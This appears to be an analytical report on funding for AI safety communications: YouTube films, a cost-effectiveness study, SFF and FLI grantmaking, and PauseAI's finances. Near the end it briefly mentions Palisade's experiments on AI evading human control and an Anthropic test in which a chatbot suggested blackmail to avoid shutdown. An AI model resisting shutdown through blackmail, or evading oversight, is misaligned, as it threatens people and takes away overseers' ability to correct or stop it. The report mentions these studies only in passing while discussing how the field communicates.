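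Messinger was right when she warned in September that one big success was a poor guide to the next. The second film got less than a third of the first film's views and cost more than three times as much per hour watched. It was still far more popular than the team had originally hoped the first would be.

Messinger acknowledged that she did not know what an hour of viewing was worth. Viewers were less likely than readers of the charity's website to be the people it wanted to recruit, and they probably paid less attention, but most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She wrote that reasonable estimates of the value of an hour of viewing ranged from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour's reading on the website. On that basis, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first film, and between about $1.17 and $117 for the second.

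According to Messinger, even the pessimistic end of the range compared well with other programmes that the charity considered worthwhile. But the range was based on judgement rather than viewer data, and a hundredfold range is little help in deciding whether to spend the next $170,000 on a film or on more careers advisers. Messinger had no good information on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but was not sure how.

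The films also revived the worry that mass media strips out nuance. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the first film left out how heavily *AI 2027* relied on its authors' guesses, and that it implied more agreement among experts than there was. AI also progresses considerably faster in the scenario than in the forecast 80,000 Hours adopted a few months later. A film can reasonably explore a future that its makers expect to come more slowly, as long as viewers know this. Some YouTube commenters called the film speculative or alarmist, but 97% of those who rated it liked it.

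Messinger found that very few viewers of the second film seemed angry, though it could have provoked a partisan argument. Some viewers thought it was too hard on Musk, and others thought it was too kind to him.

### Saying more in 2026

Messinger and Floyd (2026) explained in *New Video* that their first two films had addressed the channel's main message only indirectly. The third, released in March 2026, set out a complete argument that humanity might lose control of AI and die out. It adapted MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the makers said where they disagreed with the book. The film drew on a five-hour interview with Nate Soares and also featured a sitting member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. By its release, the first film had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

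The team tried harder this time to tell viewers what to do next, and built a new web page to help. One viewer asked whether the film was too technical for a general audience and whether anyone had tested it on one. The film came out about five months after the previous one, although Messinger had said that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad to her, given how soon AGI might arrive. Scripts took the longest, so the team planned to have three people write in parallel. It had also taken on Brooks full time, hired an operations associate, and contracted another editor and an animator. As of May, 80,000 Hours had recently grown to 50 staff and was hiring for video and several other teams.

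The charity's writing became blunter too. On the Effective Altruism Forum in October, Messinger (2026) answered a critic of the charity's focus on AI by writing, "I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI." She was speaking for herself, but had let colleagues suggest edits. A month later, in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours urged people who could not change jobs to tell friends and family candidly about their fears, post about them repeatedly and contact their elected representatives. He wrote that many people "keep quiet" and should not. He thought the public could have an enormous effect, probably larger than the AI companies'.

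This is close to the opposite of the quiet norms and goes well beyond careers advice. One of the videos Wiblin suggested sending to friends was a film about AI by Kurzgesagt, which Open Philanthropy had funded. 80,000 Hours has clearly changed its staffing and its message. How much its finances have changed is harder to judge, because the combined cost of the two films in the retrospective, about $334,000, is not the programme's annual budget.

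### How much attention a dollar buys

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, by Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, was a first attempt to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health charities. Chen works at Manifund, and Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, makes grants through it. Manifund wanted better evidence because videos were some of the most popular projects on its platform, and it was considering a fellowship for video creators at Mox, its venue in San Francisco. Chen and Abramovitch had an interest in the answer, but they published their spreadsheet so that other people could change the numbers.

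Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score for each channel. Abramovitch collected views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video, unless the creator gave him better data. He counted creators' unpaid time as a cost, because they could have been doing something else, and subtracted any advertising and sponsorship income from the total.

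A reader tried the method on *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total viewing time was 507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 minutes. The reader did not know the film's cost, so they used the $20,000 prize it had won instead, which gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. Another creator thought Shepherd might have spent less than $10,000, which would at least double the figure, though that cost would exclude the value of her time.

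The three quality factors then adjust this number. Audience quality is 1 for a random person from anywhere in the world and higher for people who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average Rob Miles video. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

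*Writing Doom* shows how much these ratings matter. The table takes its 228 minutes per dollar and applies the combined ratings that Abramovitch gave to four other sets of videos:

| Ratings borrowed from | Combined factor | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 0.1 | 23 |
| The Inside View, Trazzi's YouTube channel | 0.2 | 46 |
| Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast | 2.4 | 548 |
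| Rob Miles | 12 | 2,738 |

The same film, with the same viewers and budget, can score 120 times better or worse depending on someone's opinion of its audience and message. In the study's example, a donor who would most like viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and who cares half as much about a pause, should give a video calling for a pause an alignment rating of 0.5. A donor who thought a pause would be harmful would give it a negative rating, and the video would then score worse the more people watched it. Open Philanthropy's problem of sign uncertainty therefore remains, as uncertainty about the alignment rating.

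### The ranking

AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, were among the best performers. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than long podcasts or short clips. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar spent on YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes of attention, or 24 for the Super Bowl if its audience is rated generously. These figures exclude the cost of making the advertisement.

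The scores depend heavily on how income is counted. Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years, including its host's time, but brought in $500,000. Counting only the remaining $250,000 as its cost triples its score. That makes sense for a donor, who has to cover only the shortfall, but it is less useful to a new creator who wants to know what building such a channel takes. Abramovitch acknowledged that a podcast that pays for itself "somewhat breaks" the formula.

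Rational Animations, a channel that makes elaborate animated films, had the most views but ranked eighth because of its large budget. It had received $4,395,132 in grants, and Abramovitch said it had spent more than all the other channels combined. It ranked eighth with or without the quality factors, so his opinion of its audience did not affect its position. The ranking may still be slightly unfair to the channel, because films continue to get views for years after the money is spent.

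Open Philanthropy had given Rational Animations $2.785 million of this money. That is slightly more than its combined grants to the AI Safety Communications Centre and FAR.AI, and it brings the funder's known spending on AI communications to about $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy was cautious about publicity but still paid for popular films by a channel devoted largely to AI risk. By Chen and Abramovitch's measure, these films were one of the more expensive ways to get people's attention.

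### Disputes over the numbers

Several creators said that the data were wrong. Abramovitch had estimated that Miles's work cost about $1 million over ten years and drew 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 and that his own channel had 46 million minutes. He estimated the total at 144 million including his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Using $300,000 and 144 million minutes raises his result before the quality factors from about 32 minutes per dollar to about 480. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include years when Miles had paid for his own work, which explains part of the gap but not the difference in viewer-minutes.

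Trazzi objected in most detail. He said the study had understated the watch time of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. He also thought it should count only the $8,000 in costs since his grant began. Abramovitch insisted on $26,000, which included earlier weeks of unpaid work, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Abramovitch seems right about that, but even at $26,000, Trazzi's corrected watch time of 4.15 million minutes comes to 160 minutes per dollar, against 18 in the study. Abramovitch said he had asked for the watch time and received only the number of views. Trazzi said the request had come on the day of publication.

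They also disagreed about quality. Trazzi raised the combined rating of his YouTube channel from 0.2 to 2.7 and that of his clips from 0.1 to 1.0. He had an obvious interest in higher ratings, but he gave reasons for them, including that most of his TikTok viewers were over 25 and more than half lived in rich countries. Abramovitch replied that he wanted people to enter their own ratings. This makes the method's subjectivity clear, but it also leaves funders without a single ranking to follow.

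His evidence for the highest rating was thin. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and they all mentioned Miles first. Three people also told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles. But 46 of the 50 were people he met at Mox or a San Francisco social event. Trazzi pointed out that Miles had been making these videos for longer than almost anyone else, so people near the field were bound to know him. The rating may suit a funder that wants to recruit researchers, but it is much less suitable for one that wants to reach voters.

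Another reader questioned whether attention should be measured in minutes, since the first minute someone spends on AI risk probably matters more than the hundredth. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video would produce more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but would definitely prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He doubted that anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long.

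Which format looks best depends largely on the unit of measurement. When a critic ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 5 for Rational Animations. That ranking fits Chen's original expectation that cheap videos would win. He had been surprised that AI in Context could spend over $100,000 on a video and still do well.

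The host of Doom Debates, a new channel that did badly, complained that the study compared the channel's first year with other channels' tenth. Abramovitch did not want to score predicted growth, because every creator would predict high growth. Another reader noticed that the study covered only channels that had survived. A funder who backs ten new channels will also pay for the ones that fail, so the average return is probably lower than the ranking suggests.

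### What viewers did afterwards

One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out. Donors to malaria charities care about bed nets because the nets prevent malaria, and researchers have measured how well they work. Nobody has similarly measured the effect of minutes of AI safety video. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted people to think, change careers, protest or write to their governments.

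Trazzi gave an example where someone had counted viewers' actions. In May 2025 the small channel Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives about AI with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. According to Trazzi, a film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

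He thought the difference was that Siliconversations had devoted the whole video to sending an email, while the larger channel had mostly explained AI risk. Viewing time can therefore be a poor guide to whether viewers act, but the comparison doesn't show which video did more good. An email may have no effect on the politician who gets it, and Trazzi noted that a career change can take years. He suggested treating videos as stages, with short clips introducing the subject and longer ones persuading people to act, and comparing each video only with others at the same stage.

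The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveys people who have seen its material. Its founder reported that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk, and that the change persisted. This is evidence that media work can change opinions. The group used the 22% figure to estimate that it had convinced about 1.8 million people, but this estimate is much weaker evidence because it relies on circulation figures that the founder thought might be too high, and because many people who buy a newspaper never read a particular article.

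The group has also used its surveys on some YouTube videos, but 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published anything similar for AI in Context. When a reader asked at the end of 2025 what the channel was trying to achieve, Messinger replied that the team did not yet have a final measure of success and did not know how much impact it was having. She called this its biggest open question and hoped for an answer within six months. The reader worked in animal welfare, where campaigners have made many documentaries but still lack clear evidence that the films are a cost-effective way to help animals.

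### Paying for new creators

Chen and Abramovitch did not think their study should cause large shifts in funding, but it helped justify at least one new programme. Mox advertised a paid three-month fellowship for 20 creators, arguing that a dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 viewer-minutes. This assumed that newcomers would do about as well as established channels, which was optimistic because the study had left out the failures.

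Chen then started a smaller programme, the Frame Fellowship, with Akshyae Singh, a recent graduate who had organised campaigns with video creators. It offered ten people eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing and a stipend. One person it accepted was still raising funds on Manifund for travel and living costs shortly before the start, so money may have been tight at first.

The first group ran from January to March 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. Afterwards 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, so the fellowship did bring new creators more money. But its organisers reported neither its cost nor how long people watched,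 so nobody can compare it with the 120 minutes per dollar that Mox had used to justify the idea. The organisers' first lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning to make more videos and test more ideas. That may be sensible advice for a beginner on YouTube, but following it does not show donors whether the videos work.

Singh also asked for money on Manifund to pay existing creators directly. The largest version of the proposal would have paid 100 creators a total of $55,000 for about 275 videos. He predicted 11 to 14 million views, at $3.90 to $5 per thousand views. The first AI in Context film cost about $18 per thousand views, but people watched it for nine minutes on average, and Singh's price per view does not account for how long people would watch.

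Larger sums may come from Coefficient Giving, whose new communications grantmaker has a background in film. Frame ran a second, longer programme from September to November. *Meet the Fellows* lists 14 people, including a former CNBC correspondent, a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, and an advertising director with two Cannes awards. Six were to work with existing organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and wanted help attracting more applicants.

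## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute: donors who backed public campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which gave money to some of the Frame fellows, has its own programme for video creators and began buying television advertisements in 2026. It is funded mostly by one enormous gift and hardly needs to raise money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) depends on a few donors, but its way of choosing grants gives unpopular projects a better chance than an ordinary committee would. Jaan Tallinn finances most of SFF's grants and has sat on FLI's board since its founding in 2014.

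### How SFF decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve advisers, called recommenders, took part in 2025. They estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each application, then revised their figures after talking to each other. Tallinn similarly estimated the value of letting each recommender direct more of his money. Software simulated many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn made some final adjustments.

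One recommender who strongly favours a group can therefore get it funded even if the others are unmoved. SFF intends this, and says the system generally favours things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that all of them are excited to fund.

A simplified calculation shows the advantage of this rule and its danger. Suppose six recommenders consider a good project whose merits are hard to see, and each has an independent 30% chance of seeing them. The chance that at least four do is about 7%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Suppose instead that the project is harmful and each recommender has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. At least four will almost never make that mistake, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The real odds are less extreme, because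 the recommenders discuss their views and Tallinn makes the final decision. But the danger is greatest for projects that could backfire, and Open Philanthropy thought a lot of policy work could.

SFF divided its recommenders into three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with AI and concentrated authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. Recommenders in all three tracks could consider any application, but their support for MIRI differed widely. Of the $1,607,000 that SFF recommended for MIRI, most of it as matching money, $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, although two of the Main Track's six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI.

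SFF also simulated a thirteenth recommender by averaging everyone's estimates with equal weight, which is roughly how a committee would behave. The simulation allocated nothing to MIRI, but it covered only $3.58 million. A committee allocating the whole budget might have recommended a grant to MIRI, though probably one much smaller than $1.6 million.

A project can also receive a recommendation when some recommenders openly oppose it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed it.

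### Tallinn's priorities and his giving

Tallinn wants governments to restrict AI. He was an early investor in Anthropic, but Semafor reported in April 2023 that he considered the company's powerful new models too risky. He had come to believe that governments could help most by capping the computing power companies may use to train new models. This is milder than MIRI's worldwide halt, though a low enough cap would have much the same effect. Tallinn was still connected to the cautious funders. When Anthropic was choosing its board, he had argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants.

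His priorities affect SFF's grants in several ways. He chooses which recommenders to trust and how much money to entrust to each. He or an SFF adviser also picks the "speculators", who approve quick early grants, and SFF expects them to take his priorities into account. In 2024 SFF ran a separate $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms built into AI chips that could verify or enforce limits on their use. Such mechanisms would make a cap on computing power much easier to enforce.

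The annual totals below, except for 2025 and 2026, add up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Year | Total | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0M | One round, in the last quarter |
| 2020 | $5.4M | |
| 2021 | $19.4M | |
| 2022 | $18.1M | |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Includes $9.6M that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised |
| 2024 | $24.0M | Includes the round for chip mechanisms |
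| 2025 | $34.9M | |
| 2026 | $63M | Main round only; $29M came from Dustin Moskovitz |

SFF's giving more than doubled in 2023, then fell by over 40% in 2024, so it did not grow steadily after ChatGPT's release. Without Moskovitz's contribution, the main 2026 round would have been about the same size as the 2025 round.

These rounds are only part of Tallinn's philanthropy. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge that committed him to giving at least $42 million in 2024, the value of 20,000 ether (a cryptocurrency) at that year's lowest price of $2,100. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he funded $51 million in grants that year, more than twice the total from SFF's rounds. A count of SFF's grants could therefore miss a good deal of what he spends on communications.

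### What the 2025 round paid for

Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round, so it is a better guide to his choices than the 2026 round. SFF describes its grants as "general support", so they can only be classified by what each recipient mainly does. The table includes groups that mainly inform the press or the public about AI, or mainly campaign or lobby for policies. It leaves out research groups and think tanks that do some of this on the side. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

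| Group | Main work | Total | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and advocacy | 1,635 | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 |
| MIRI | Public warning and policy | 1,607 | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Support for reporters | 783 | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | 772 | 445 | 228 | 0 | 98 |
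| Encode | Youth-led advocacy | 516 | 12 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| Center for Humane Technology | Public campaigns about technology | 468 | 344 | 92 | 0 | 32 |
| Secure AI Project | Advocacy for AI safety laws | 383 | 33 | 331 | 19 | 0 |
| All seven | | 6,164 | 2,124 | 3,347 | 67 | 625 |
| Share of all money recommended | | 18% | 14% | 24% | 4% | 17% |

The seven groups received 18% of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended, but the share depends on what is counted. MIRI planned to spend about 40% of its budget on outreach, and counting only 40% of its grant would lower the share to 15%. Adding five groups that mix research with public persuasion would raise it to 32%: the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*; Palisade Research; the Foundation for American Innovation; CivAI, which demonstrates what AI can do; and the Center for AI Safety itself.

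Palisade shows why the line is hard to draw. It runs experiments on how AI can evade human control, but its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that such research was now plentiful and the field needed people to explain it to the public. He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders.

In the simulated average, these seven groups received 17% of the money, almost the same share as in the round as a whole, so averaging everyone's opinion would not have ended funding for communications and advocacy. But nearly two-thirds of their share went to a centre that supports journalists, and MIRI, Encode and the Secure AI Project got nothing. The S-Process seems to have affected which of the field's advocates received money more than how much they received overall.

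The choice of advisers probably mattered too. Besides MIRI's two leaders, they included Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI. Green-Lowe had complained that AI safety grantmakers were mostly researchers who did not understand politics. Several of Tallinn's advisers explained AI risk to the public for a living, though none were lobbyists. SFF had also backed Green-Lowe's group before it closed.

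SFF very likely spent more on communications and advocacy in 2025 than it did before ChatGPT, because the 2025 amount, $6.2 million, is over a third of everything SFF gave in 2022. The 2025 figures don't show whether communications and advocacy also took a larger share of its money.

SFF put this money into communications and advocacy with roughly a twelfth of the budget of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has still spent more in total. But its known grants for AI communications and to Americans for Responsible Innovation were spread over several years, and SFF committed more than half that amount in a single round.

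### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) owes its independence to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and says it serves partly as an endowment. Before the gift, FLI had raised money much as other AI safety groups did. Its earlier backers included Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy (about $1.9 million) and SFF ($500,000), according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute*.

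In 2024 FLI spent about $17 million and received $85,000 from individual and new donors, enough for less than two days of expenses. Its endowment covered the rest. Losing all of that year's donors would have had little effect on FLI's finances, whereas the Center for AI Policy had to close within weeks of running short of money.

FLI's approximate, unaudited accounts for 2024 divide the $17 million as follows:

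| Category | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | 49% | $8.3M |
| Personnel | 20% | $3.4M |
| Contractors and professional fees | 13% | $2.2M |
| Media and outreach | 11% | $1.9M |
| Events and travel | 5% | $0.9M |
| Office and other expenses | 2% | $0.3M |

The $1.9 million for media and outreach excludes the salaries of FLI's communications staff and any grants to other groups for communications, so the full cost is higher. FLI has a head of communications, Ben Cumming, and had more than 35 full-time staff by February 2026, but it does not publish how many work on communications.

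### Videos and television advertisements

In 2025 FLI launched a "digital media accelerator", which pays people to make content about AI safety. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and according to its application form, it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Cumming described the accelerator to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which called such videos a change of strategy for a movement whose donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions.

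The advertising campaign was much larger. In February 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human". That is more than four times what FLI spent on media and outreach in all of 2024. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, some of which were considering new AI laws. The North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that $1.2 million of the money was for television, streaming and online advertisements in that state. FLI planned to give video creators the same amount in a year.

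Chen and Abramovitch's estimates suggest that this is an expensive way to get attention, since they found good AI safety channels far more cost-effective than paid promotion. But FLI was trying to influence state lawmakers, and advertisements let it choose which state's voters would see the message, which a YouTube channel with a worldwide audience cannot easily do.

The advertisements do not dwell on extinction. One, called "Hands", praises the people who built America with their hands and says that a machine cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. The press release discusses jobs, children and privacy, and quotes Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In March FLI also began working with the state of Florida on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

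FLI has stated its fears much more bluntly elsewhere than on television. It organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories included AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and five Nobel laureates. Because FLI had its own money, it did not have to rely on other funders, but on television it still had to appeal to voters who rank extinction last among their worries about AI.

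### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The same broad message helped FLI find allies. In March 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed the principles, which included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. FLI then held a one-day assembly in Washington that drew more than 650 people.

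In September, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The businessman Frank McCourt founded Project Liberty to give people more control over their data. He and FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, are two of the coalition's five co-founders. FLI sits on its steering committee with Project Liberty, the Canadian research institute Mila, the Omidyar philanthropic group and a firm called Ergo Impact.

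The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate policy, design alternative AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, and create demand for better products. It will also develop campaigns using messages that have been shown to move people "from concern to action". Its members include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. The coalition gives no budget on its website, so FLI's share of the funding is unclear.

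A coalition this broad can reach people who would ignore an AI safety group, but its members have different priorities. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that FLI's new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. If members have to agree on campaigns, they will agree more easily about data and children than about a ban on superintelligence.

### Did these donors change?

FLI favoured publicity long before 2023. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones, and began giving an annual award to people who had done exceptional good without much recognition. The first went to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped prevent a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis. FLI continued this work with the pause letter of 2023.

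The large campaigns probably came when they did because FLI had been waiting for a receptive public and for partners outside AI safety. Cumming told the Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. New money can't explain the timing, because Buterin's gift arrived more than a year before ChatGPT and nearly five years before the first "Protect What's Human" advertisement. Even in 2024, FLI spent only about a ninth of its budget on media and outreach.

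Tallinn's view of how to make AI safer changed more clearly than his view of publicity. He had supported a public-facing group since 2014. He had also invested in AI companies in the hope of making them safer, but by 2023 he wanted governments to limit what those companies could build. Buterin's gift came without conditions, and FLI says he has no role in its decisions, so the gift is weak evidence of what he thinks of public campaigns.

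### Plain speech and one donor's judgement

Groups with independent money can say things that other funders or the AI companies would dislike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer there was a real risk of people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. FLI accepts no donations from large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI, so it could call for a ban on superintelligence without worrying about its next grant.

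The separation is incomplete because Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is on FLI's board. FLI says he is the only donor who influences its positions. There is no sign that his investment has softened FLI's criticism, but a rule against donations from AI companies does not cover a director's investments in them.

More cautious funders have reason to worry about FLI's independence. Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy feared that advocates would win short-term victories with bad arguments. Nobody outside FLI can stop it from running a campaign that the rest of the field considers harmful, and other groups would share the consequences because politicians and reporters tend to treat AI safety as one movement. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. He has political reasons to say so, but Merve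 Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has also complained that money on both sides has polarised the subject and drawn attention away from civil rights. Her organisation has since joined the Pro-Human AI Coalition, so she apparently does not think working with FLI makes this worse.

Donors who pay video creators also can't fully control how the videos present the subject, because creators attract viewers with titles and stories. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then drew 10 million views. The murder detail came from Anthropic's paper, but Levin was nervous about this sort of emphasis.

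The worry about one donor's judgement also applies to the cautious side. Good Ventures supplied most of the largest funder's money, and its preferences helped keep much of the field quiet. SFF at least publishes how much each track recommended for every grant and marks the grants that a recommender opposed, though three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. It has also tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn by making about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations matching pledges, which groups could collect only by raising money from other donors.

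## Grassroots groups and their difficulty in raising money

FLI could afford television advertisements, but grassroots groups, which organise ordinary people as volunteers, have very little money. They hold protests, start local chapters and train their members to write to politicians and meet them. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) compiled a list of these groups in late November and called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates also said that the groups needed more money within weeks rather than months, because the chance to slow down AI would probably be short.

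Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, in January 2026, and so is not neutral. The groups wrote most of the roundup's entries themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims.

By 2026 the rest of the field accepted grassroots work, at least in words. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists Pause AI among its supporters, alongside FLI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, thought large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already wanted AI developed more carefully, but that few people cared enough to make governments act. Grassroots groups aim to turn that mild agreement into political pressure.

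### Two groups called PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat server. It is now a federation of national groups in more than 15 countries, and it wants a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own accounts.

In June 2026 the PauseAI federation appealed for money. Da Rui and Fournes (2026) reported in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the federation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, and would run out of money in October. They gave only a total, without yearly figures or a list of donors. The federation's formal accounts don't separate the early years either, because its first accounting period ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025.

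Some of PauseAI's fundraising has been very small. One Christmas appeal sought €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, so that people who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends could lead a chapter. PauseAI has also given volunteers more than €40,000 in small grants for their own projects.

PauseAI US had revenue of $288,319 in 2024 and spent $249,095, according to Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofit financial data. It ended the year with net assets of $39,224, enough for about eight weeks at that rate of spending. In 2026 it had three employees. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* lists PauseAI US among the groups looking for funds.

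These sums are very small by the standards of AI safety. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, the month PauseAI expected to run out of money. That payment to a research group was almost 38 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. It is unclear how much PauseAI's appeal raised.

### What PauseAI would do with more money

Fournes, who became chief executive in December 2025, had worked for PauseAI full time and unpaid for two years. He and da Rui argued that lobbyists can convince politicians that AI is dangerous without giving them any reason to act, because acting means fighting a rich industry over a subject few voters mention. They said this had happened at their February 2026 conference in the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Politicians sometimes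 ask for public support as a polite way of declining, so her answer is only modest evidence that she would have acted with that support.

PauseAI wants voters to make themselves visible. Its French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and its supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers in a campaign about jobs. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer across the federation, more than it can take on. The movement is still small, however. In February, PauseAI helped organise a march in London that drew about 300 people, and the federation calls it the largest AI safety protest to date.

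PauseAI set out what it would do at three levels of funding:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The present executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1M | Two more regional organisers, directors of operations, policy and fundraising, and new chapters in Asia |
| About $3.5M | Five regional organisers, senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, paid campaigns and about ten times as much support for chapters |

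Fournes, who was seeking the funding, was more than 80% confident that a tenfold increase in resources could produce a large and effective movement in under two years. That is a bold forecast. But even the most expensive plan would cost only about 0.35% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, so a funder could think the plan would probably fail and still consider it worth funding. The low cost is much less reassuring to a funder who worries that the movement could do more harm than good.

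### Reasons for refusing

The most detailed objections to funding PauseAI came from potential donors and colleagues who replied to its appeal. They did not speak for the large funders, though several of their concerns resemble the doubts Levin expressed in December 2023 about pause campaigns.

Levin feared that a protest group could provoke a backlash among the experts whom policymakers trust, and lose more influence than its marches gain. One reader, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, noted that FLI's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one by PauseAI, and suspected that PauseAI had a poor reputation. Fournes attributed the gap to PauseAI's small network and budget, but he also said that people like Yoshua Bengio kept some distance from the group to protect a middle-ground position. Bengio had signed FLI's statement, so a lack of money cannot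 be the whole explanation.

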